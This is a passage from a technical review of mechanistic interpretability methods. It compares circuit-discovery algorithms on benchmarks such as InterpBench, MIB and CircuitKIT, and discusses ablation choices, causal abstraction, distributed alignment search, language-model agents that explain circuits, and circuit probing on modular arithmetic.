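On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as those from EAP. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement, where EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. At 100 or 200 edges, the clean-up step deleted EAP's circuits entirely. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which this task requires. But on the John and Mary task, when faithfulness was measured by the margin between the two names, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact interventions soon passed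 0.8.

### Five methods on 16 known circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran these methods on the 16 main networks in InterpBench, whose training forces them to follow a known program. For each network and method, they varied the threshold or λ to build an ROC curve over edges. The answer key has one unit per attention head, so they merged each head's query, key and value before scoring.

The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen area under the curve for ACDC is larger than a randomly chosen one for the other method, with ties counting as half.

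| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC was clearly better than EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. Its advantage over node-level probing is partly due to the scoring. Node-level probing returns no edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found if both its ends were in the circuit. In a chain from A to B to C, a method that correctly found all three nodes would also be scored as finding a false edge from A to C.

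The test found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 networks does not rule out a modest difference. ACDC's advantage over edge-level probing is statistically significant but tiny. An effect size of 0.541 is too small to give a p-value of 0.028 in the unpaired test they name, so the p-values probably come from a paired test, which compares the methods network by network. If so, ACDC was slightly ahead fairly often. However, every method except EAP beat it on the network that checks whether a token's length is odd or even.

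Gupta and colleagues suspect that EAP did badly because the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until every swap gave the required answer. They did not test this explanation, and it is incomplete. The area under the curve depends only on how a method ranks the edges, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor would not change it. The gradients would have to be misleadingly small for some true edges, as in the example with the flat function. EAP-IG's much better results are consistent with this. But edge-level probing also relies on gradients, and it came close to ACDC. If the unusual training is the cause, EAP might do better on ordinary networks, although it also did worse than EAP-IG on GPT-2 small.

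The area under the curve does not show whether a method's errors are mostly false edges or missing ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts both on 16 InterpBench networks and finds that missing edges made up about 72% of the errors for EAP and 75% for EAP-IG. EAP-IG missed 1.65 true edges per network on average. These percentages depend on the cutoff, since one that kept more edges would miss fewer true edges but include more false ones.

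Tan and colleagues reran all five methods in 2026 alongside two that learn to recognise circuits. The first is a graph neural network they trained on other networks with known circuits. It reached a median area of 0.946 on 16 networks it had not seen. Without the connections that let it combine information from neighbouring edges, it reached 0.926. The second, which needs no known circuits for training, reached 0.950. Tan and colleagues describe both as competitive with the older five, but do not claim that their graph network is the best method.

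Their rerun also showed that many of the benchmark's networks share circuits. To avoid having related networks in both training and testing, they compared the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks. After merging the inputs to each head, they found that 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others. Averaging a method's score over the whole collection would therefore count a few circuits many times. They also left out one network because the released version was defective.

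### Scoring against circuits found by hand

Before InterpBench, researchers mostly compared discovery methods on circuits that people had worked out by hand in ordinary language models. Conmy and colleagues had found that subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC on those circuits and on a few compiled networks. InterpBench's result may be clearer because its reference circuits are more reliable, because it has more tasks, or because of peculiarities in its networks.

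There is good reason to distrust the old reference circuit for the John and Mary task. It leaves out GPT-2 small's first MLP because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. But Gupta and colleagues report that replacing this MLP's output with its value on another input changed the answer 99.9% of the time. A method that correctly included the MLP would therefore score lower when compared with the reference circuit.

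Results from CircuitKIT, a software library that runs 13 discovery algorithms and evaluates their output, show how much this can matter. Seth and colleagues, who built the library, used it to apply six of the algorithms to the John and Mary task, with the same node budget for each. The table covers five of them. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a curved path between the two inputs, and contextual decomposition tracks how much of each activation comes from a chosen source. Recovery is the share of the reference circuit's 15 heads that were among a method's 15 highest-scoring nodes.

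| Method | Faithfulness, rest of network corrupted | Faithfulness, rest set to zero | Recovery | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% | 25 |

Contextual decomposition found a faithful circuit that contained no heads from the reference circuit. Twelve of its 15 highest-scoring nodes were MLPs, which the reference cannot include, so its recovery could not have exceeded 20%. This comparison cannot show whether it found a different part of the same mechanism or something else that happens to preserve the behaviour.

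ACDC, which did best on InterpBench, did worst here. Seth and colleagues attribute this to the fixed budget. ACDC's procedure determines how many edges to keep, and forcing its result into a set number of nodes discards much of what it found. EAP, the weakest method on InterpBench, did well. So far, no ranking of these algorithms holds across both kinds of test.

### How the type of ablation changes the result

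The same EAP-GP circuit has perfect faithfulness in one column of the table and poor faithfulness in the next. Seth and colleagues included several types of ablation in CircuitKIT because Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had shown that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

One source of disagreement is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads outside their GPT-2 circuit with averages, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's margin between the two names. This leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including those outside the proposed circuit. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average margin was close to 150% of the original, much further from the full model's behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that ablating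 only nodes can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components can use connections that the discovery method never identified.

The choice of replacement values also matters. Zeros and values from another prompt are both valid, but they give the circuit different tasks. Every prompt in the John and Mary task calls for a name, so values from another such prompt still carry that information, and the circuit only has to work out which name is right. With zeros, the circuit must also work out that a name should come next, which takes more components.

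Even a compiled network can have more than one correct circuit, because which edges it needs depends on what replaces the ablated values. In Conmy and colleagues' tests on two Tracr networks, ACDC did perfectly when it replaced values with zeros but poorly when it used values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues traced the poor results, which had looked like a weakness of ACDC, to the answer key, which listed the edges the network needs when everything else is set to zero. Some of those edges carry the same information for every input, so using a value from another input changes nothing, and ACDC was right to remove them. After Miller and colleagues redefined the key to match the ablation and made all three methods in the comparison ablate edges, each method recovered the circuits perfectly.

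### Consistency across examples and tasks

Most evaluations average over many inputs and cover one task at a time. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it is specific to that task. They studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary task and school science questions. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching, which replaces EAP's gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation. That technique was also first developed for scoring inputs.

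For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of nodes with the highest scores as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these. They then calculated:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the circuits of the other five tasks

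They did this once with whole heads and MLPs as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons:

| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were stable, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage to a task as ablating its own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

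Li and Subramani also separated the components that two tasks shared from those that only one used. Ablating the shared components hurt performance most on every task except addition. The components exclusive to the addition circuit accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. So a circuit of heads and MLPs can be specific to one task, at least for arithmetic, but most of these circuits weren't.

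The circuits could still be correct despite these figures, because the models may use the same MLPs for every task and different science questions may need different neurons. The disagreement between the two methods is harder to explain away. Their circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The circuit a researcher reports for a task may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

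### Comparing circuits between two networks

Sheng and Fu examined another source of variation, the criterion for deciding whether two networks share a circuit. Four of their nine proof tasks need a single proof rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. The other five combine rules, for example to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. Their ordinary network and the one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero each have 1,024 attention heads.

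When Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties between heads with equal scores, the average overlap between the two networks' ten most important heads was 0.666, or about eight heads in common. When they broke ties at random, it was 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons. They then compared groups of connections instead of heads and found an overlap of 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline. A researcher could therefore report from the same two networks either that most of the important heads were shared or that the overlap was no better than chance.

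A high overlap can also be mostly due to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from a single network, the overlap between runs was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, how they broke ties, what they compared and what overlap to expect by chance.

The extracted circuits were still informative. In the network with fewer weights, Sheng and Fu ablated the components in the circuit for a combined task that were not in the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed at 99.5% or more. An intervention can therefore show that a set of components matters for one task in one network, even when there is only poor evidence that another network uses the same set.

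### What a known circuit settles

Sheng and Fu know the rules of their tasks but not the algorithms their networks learned, so they cannot tell which measure of overlap is right. With a known circuit, they could tell, and they could also check whether EAP-IG or relevance patching was closer to the true circuit where the two disagree. Ties would be less of a problem too, because a tester could break them in many random orders, score each result against the known circuit, and see how much the score changes.

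Comparing a circuit with the true one also exposes circuits that reproduce the behaviour with the wrong parts. Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods on ten InterpBench tasks, with circuits of the same size as the known one. EAP-IG's circuits gave the same answers as the full network at least 99.7% of the time on average. On nine of the ten tasks, they matched the full network more often than the known circuit did, so they must have differed from the known circuit. A researcher who didn't know the true circuit would have had good reason to prefer EAP-IG's on those tasks.

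Faithfulness is not a reliable guide for choosing between circuits, even when the true circuit is known. Geng and colleagues took pairs of circuits that the same method had found for the same task and checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also agreed more often with the full network on new inputs. When the replacement values came from other inputs, the higher-scoring circuit was the worse one in 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs on the InterpBench tasks, depending on the method, and in 13.2% to 24.4% on four tasks in pretrained language models. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of agreement below 0.4 percentage points on InterpBench and below 2 on the language models. When the replacement values were zeros, mistakes were usually more frequent, and for edge-level subnetwork probing on the language models they reduced agreement by 11.75 points on average.

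They attribute this to ablation changing the conditions in which the circuit runs. The remaining components receive inputs that never occur in the intact network, and some circuits perform better on these inputs than others for reasons unrelated to the real mechanism. To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so some rankings could have been corrected by chance, but each correction also had to hold on new inputs. The measure of agreement has the same limitation because it also replaces everything outside the circuit.

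Researchers cannot use InterpBench to answer Li and Subramani's question about specificity, because each of its networks performs a single task. A method that always returned the same general-purpose MLPs would do poorly on a language model, but might score well on a network where those MLPs are the circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks that each implement many known circuits, so that testers could check whether a method can tell the circuits apart.

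## Testing what each part of a circuit computes

A circuit identifies the parts of a network, such as heads and MLPs, that a task depends on. To explain how the network does the task, a researcher also has to work out which intermediate variable each part computes. Most tests of what a part computes are based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

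### Matching an algorithm to a network

The researcher first writes the candidate algorithm as a causal graph, in which arrows lead to each variable from the variables that determine it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a task from psychology. Given four objects, w, x, y and z, the network must decide whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does:

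answer = ((w = x) = (y = z))

Two candidate algorithms always give the right answer. One compares w with x, compares y with z, and then compares the two results, so its graph has two intermediate variables. The other computes only whether w equals x and does everything else in a single step.

The researcher then aligns each variable with its own part of the network and specifies how to translate that part's activations into the variable's values. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that without this alignment, a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions without showing where the network represents each variable. Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every interchange intervention, so researchers report the share of interventions on which the two agree.

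Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The algorithm copies p into a variable V₁ and q into V₂, and outputs true if both are 1. The network has two neurons:

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = true if H₁ + H₂ > 1.8

It is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher aligns V₁ with H₁ and V₂ with H₂, then swaps V₁ and H₁ with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, V₁ becomes 1 and the output becomes true. In the network, H₁ takes the value 0.60 from the source while H₂ stays at 0.94, and the total of 1.54 is too low. This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source:

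interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps = 15/16 = 94%

Only four of the 16 swaps should change the answer, however, and the network gets three of those right, or 75%.

The problem is the alignment. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so each neuron carries a mixture of p and q. Rotating the activations back separates them again:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂ = p

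Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂ = q

If the researcher swaps Y₁ instead of H₁ and then undoes the rotation, the results of all 16 swaps match the algorithm. So the network does implement the algorithm, but no single neuron holds either variable.

### Learning where a variable sits

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, it rotates the base and source activations with the same matrix R, copies some of the source's coordinates into the base, and rotates the result back:

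new activation = R⁻¹(Rh_base, with the chosen coordinates taken from Rh_source)

The network then continues from the new activation. Training adjusts R to make the algorithm's answer more likely:

loss = −sum over swaps of log P(the algorithm's output after the same swap)

The network's weights stay fixed, whereas interchange intervention training changes them to fit the algorithm. The researcher must choose how many coordinates each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that also learns this number, using an adjustable mask over the coordinates. The coordinates that belong to no variable hold whatever else the network represents, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

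On the task with four objects, the search found a perfect alignment between a small trained network and the algorithm with two comparisons. It also scored 100% on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word. The candidate variable for that model was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal".

The two perfect scores reflected different kinds of representation. When Geiger and colleagues examined the language model more closely, they could split the supposed entailment variable into separate representations of the two words. That part of the model held the information needed to judge entailment, rather than the judgement itself. They could not split the other network's comparisons this way, and concluded that it does represent "same" and "different" independently of the objects. A component can therefore get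 a perfect score on a swap test when it holds only the information needed to compute a variable, just as the test can fail to distinguish a from a² in the arithmetic network.

### The two tracks of MIB

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark, MIB, to compare methods for both stages of this work. One track tests methods for locating circuits, and the other tests methods for locating variables. Both tracks cover the John and Mary task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private so that people cannot tune new methods to it.

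The table shows some results from the circuit track, scored by the area between each method's faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better:

| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen 2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact intervention on each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
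| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gradient scores for whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

EAP-IG did best on average across tasks and models, with plain EAP and the learned mask often close behind. Information flow routes, which keep a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, involve no intervention and did much worse. Whole nodes did badly partly because Mueller and colleagues count all of a node's outgoing edges when they measure a circuit's size.

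EAP and EAP-IG also had an advantage because their search, like the final test, replaced ablated values with values from a paired input. Versions of EAP that searched with average values instead usually scored worse, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

The variable track uses interchange intervention accuracy for most tasks. Mueller and colleagues compared alignment search with methods that describe an activation in some other way and then learn a mask to select which parts of the description to swap. The simplest uses the neurons, here meaning the individual entries of the activation vector. Another uses principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A third uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. The table gives the average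 accuracy across layers for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask over neurons | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
| Mask over principal components | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) | 37% (56%) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
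| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

Alignment search performed best on nearly every variable. This is unsurprising, since it is the only method that uses the candidate algorithm to construct its directions. The other methods use the algorithm only to choose among existing directions or features.

The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer, because the mask gives both the same help. The autoencoders brought no general improvement, which is a poor result for a method meant to find better units than neurons. However, the researchers had already named every variable in the test, so the result doesn't show whether autoencoders can help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

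No method clearly found the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues report faint signs of success for Llama and results no better than chance for Gemma 2. The models may not use a carry at all, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot separate. Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex descriptions of the activations will do better.

### How many explanations pass the tests

Each of these scores applies to one proposed explanation, and a high score is much less informative if many other explanations score equally well. Méloux and colleagues counted the alternatives for a small network trained on exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. A researcher who first located a circuit and then interpreted it could therefore have arrived at any of about 45,500 explanations.

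Starting from the algorithm did not solve the problem. A search for parts of the network that matched candidate algorithms under intervention found 159 perfect mappings. Some involved different algorithms, and some placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which makes its tests easy to pass. But the number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and the problem also occurred outside logic functions. A search of part of a network trained on images of handwritten digits found 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Language models learn many tasks, which may also reduce the number, but they are far larger than these networks, which could increase it.

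### Powerful maps can fit almost any algorithm

Alignment search uses rotations, which assumes that a network stores each variable along particular straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and some networks appear to store variables in other ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what would happen if the map could be any reversible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task would then match every network that solves it, under these conditions:

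- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every input produces a different activation at each layer
- at each layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order

The conditions suggest why this is possible. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the base and source inputs and change the swapped activation into one that makes the network give the required answer. The map can supply the algorithm's variables, so the network doesn't need to contain them.

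The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train reversible neural networks to serve as maps. On the task with four objects, rotations aligned the two comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. The nonlinear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer, which removed the differences that had seemed to show where the network held its variables. The most powerful maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

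Language models gave a more extreme result. For the John and Mary task, the candidate algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. The nonlinear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the largest map was almost perfect at every stage of training. Rotations were almost perfect only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

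One candidate algorithm for the four objects, which copies the first object into its variable, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map. More importantly, a map for the John and Mary task had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not seen in training. The map had learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a variable that records their order.

Sutter and colleagues compare this to the dispute over how powerful a probe should be. A powerful map may compute the algorithm itself, while a simple one may miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated form. They see no principled way to choose between these errors, and suggest using linear maps when there is independent reason to think the variable is stored linearly.

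### Simple maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a map restricted to a rotation can join two unrelated directions into what looks like a variable. One direction distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the behaviour, while the other affects the output but is unrelated to that distinction.

A hypothetical network chooses between "is" and "are" from an activation with two entries, (g, s). The first entry represents the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and does not affect the output. The second determines the verb, which is plural if s is above 0. The activation is (−1, −0.5) for "The man" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman", so the network correctly outputs "is" for both. A researcher could rotate the activations by 45° and replace the coordinate (g + s)/√2 for "The man" with its value for "The woman". Rotating back gives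 (0, 0.5), so the network outputs "are". This result wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb.

They found the same effect in Pythia-1B with a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. The map made the gender of a subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. No researcher would believe that result, but the new map also found a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in addition, in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed to find it.

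Two checks suggest that this success was also spurious. When the researchers deleted the two coordinates the map had found, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. A model can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so this result alone does not prove that the coordinates were unused.

The other check was to move the activation around the plane formed by the two coordinates and record the answers. One diagonal separated additions with a carry from those without, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. In Pythia-1B, whether a subject is singular or plural is a genuine variable, and the direction that separated the inputs also changed the verb. A future method may therefore improve on the low scores for the carried 1 in MIB without finding a carry that the model uses.

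### Accepting more than one description

Another response is to stop expecting a successful alignment to explain a network completely. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some map, however complicated. A researcher can still use such a map to control the network in the algorithm's terms, but many true claims that a network implements an algorithm explain very little.

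They illustrate the difference with two systems for the four-object task. The first is a small hand-built network. One pair of its neurons holds ReLU(w − x) and ReLU(x − w), which are equal only when w and x are the same, and another pair does the same for y and z. This network clearly compares each pair before comparing the results. The second system computes the answer directly from all four inputs and separately records whether the first two match. Its variables can be redefined so that it counts as comparing the pairs first too, but to set one of the redefined variables, a researcher has to replace whole functions inside the system rather than just change a value.

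Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the system will do in new situations. Suppose we explain a child's success at the task with shapes and faces by saying that the child has a general notion of "same". The child should then also succeed with arrows, once they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If they don't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. By this standard, the map for the John and Mary task that failed on new names explains little, despite its high score on familiar names. The standard also allows nonlinear maps, if they reflect how the network itself handles new inputs.

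Méloux and colleagues likewise leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting and controlling a network, but researchers who want to establish which computation takes place need stricter criteria than the current ones. Someone who tests a method on a known-algorithm network wants to establish the computation, and also has an answer key that specifies which component holds each variable. The tester can therefore reject an alignment that gets every swap right using the wrong component.

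### Explanations written by AI agents

Alignment methods need a candidate algorithm, which people usually supply. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by Khan, Kohli and colleagues, tests whether language models can supply it instead. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, gives an agent the location of a circuit and examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The agent must explain what each component does and what task the network performs. The 84 circuits come from InterpBench, and their source programs provide the correct answers for all 163 components.

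The agent, HyVE, works on one component at a time. It inspects the component's activations or attention, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again. At the end, it gives each component one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for a component that combines information from several positions. Two language models score the written explanations, and the lower score counts.

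| Model running the agent | Correct component labels | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores overstate how well the agents did. "Mapper" is the right label for 72 of the 163 components, so giving every component that label would score 44%. Qwen3 Coder labelled two thirds of the components correctly, but its descriptions of what they did were poor. The task scores also need a baseline, because an agent may be able to guess the task from the examples without examining the circuit. The circuits are small too, averaging about two components each.

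The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of the failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or never settled on a hypothesis. In a trial on a larger circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

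Khan and colleagues left the John and Mary circuits out of the benchmark because descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show why this matters. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and used another model to match the agent's explanations to the published ones. The agent designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often agreed with the human ones.

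The experiments seem to have added little. The same model did about as well when Haklay and colleagues gave it a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. They also found evidence that the model had memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues. A high score for agreement with the literature may therefore reflect memorisation.

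The published explanations were not always reliable either. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described the head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative test that needs no published answer. If an agent says two components do the same job, a tester can check whether one can replace the other in the network. They present this as a first step that does not solve all the problems they identified.

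## Probes and circuits compared on modular arithmetic

Most comparisons so far have been between methods of the same kind, such as two circuit-discovery algorithms. Lepori and colleagues instead applied probes, erasure, interchange interventions and their own method, circuit probing, to the same small transformers and candidate variables. The methods' results agreed on one of the three arithmetic tasks but not on the other two.

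### How circuit probing works

Circuit probing looks for neurons within one attention or MLP block whose combined output depends only on a chosen variable. A neuron here is one column of a weight matrix in the block. As with an ordinary probe, the researcher names the variable, such as a² mod 113, and labels the inputs with its value. Circuit probing then leaves the network's weights fixed and learns only which neurons to keep, whereas an ordinary probe learns new weights.

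Each neuron gets an adjustable number s, and its weights are multiplied by a mask between 0 and 1:

mask = sigmoid(βs)

β increases after every pass through the data, up to a maximum of 200, which pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. At the end, the mask keeps neurons with a positive s and removes the others.

Training adjusts s so that the block's outputs form groups according to the variable. For each input i in a batch, it calculates how much of the output's similarity to other outputs comes from inputs with the same label:

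share for i = closeness to outputs with the same label / closeness to all outputs

loss = −(average share) + λ × (number of neurons kept)

Closeness depends on the angle between two output vectors. The loss is low when the block adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream for a = 12 and a = 101, which have the same square mod 113, whatever b is. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which removes neurons that don't help, so the best mask is empty if none do.

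The researcher then tests the circuit in two ways. A nearest-neighbour test stores the circuit's output for one random training example per label, then gives each held-out input the label of the closest stored output. Ablation inverts the mask to remove the circuit but keep the rest of the block, then measures how well the network still does its task.

The nearest-neighbour test has an unusual chance level of about 50%. The researcher stores one output for each of the 57 possible squares, each from a different value of a. If the circuit only passes on which number a was, the test succeeds for the 57 numbers with a stored output and fails for nearly all of the other 56. To score much higher, the circuit has to treat numbers with the same square, such as 12 and 101, alike.

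*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) introduced an earlier method that also learned a mask over a fixed network but trained a classifier on top. Circuit probing has no such classifier, so only the choice of neurons can adapt to the labels.

### One task on which the probes agree

The first task was (a² − b²) mod 113, which a network could also compute as (a + b) × (a − b). Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream on 60% of the possible pairs, and it answered all the others correctly. They then looked for the variables of both algorithms at the position of the final token, after the attention block:

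| Test | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing, nearest-neighbour accuracy | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Interchange interventions that match the algorithm | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Network accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Network accuracy after erasing the variable | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

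All three probing methods favour a² − b², as do the interchange interventions, which used a version of distributed alignment search. For a + b and a − b, circuit probing returned empty circuits, so ablating them changed nothing. Further training also supported a² − b², because the network learned a² mod 113 faster than a new network did but learned a + b more slowly.

The linear probe's success on a² is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Unlike a + b, a² depends on a single token, so a linear probe could read it from a network that merely copied a without squaring it. Circuit probing gives better evidence because such a network would score about 50%, not 99%.

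If the embeddings are linearly independent, an attention head can turn a into a² without a nonlinear step, because the matrices it applies to the copied vector can map each embedding to a representation of its square. A linear probe can learn the same map, so high probe accuracy can't show whether the head computes a² or only the probe does.

Erasure gave a less clear result. Removing a + b from the activations cut the network's accuracy to about 35%, although the linear probe could not read a + b from them. This is probably because Lepori and colleagues used LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for every label. With 113 labels, small chance differences between the averages can span up to 112 of the 128 dimensions, so erasing a variable that isn't there can still remove much other information. The same edits after the MLP left accuracy above 99%.

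Another method, counterfactual embeddings, failed for both a² and −b². It edits an activation by gradient descent until a probe decodes a different value, then runs the rest of the network on the edited activation. If the network uses the variable that the probe decodes, its answer should change to match the new value. The edits always changed the probes' outputs as intended, but the network gave the predicted answer only about 1% of the time. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the edits acted as adversarial examples, which changed the probe's output without giving the activation a meaningful new value. Taken alone, the 1% result would suggest that the network uses neither variable.

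Tucker and colleagues introduced counterfactual embeddings in 2021, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that they had already found the effects to vary between models and probes. Yet the original Othello-GPT experiments applied much the same procedure at several layers, and the network's moves changed as expected from the rules. A successful edit is therefore informative, but a failed one may only mean that gradient descent found an easier way to change the probe's output than changing the information the network uses.

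### Two tasks with one variable in common

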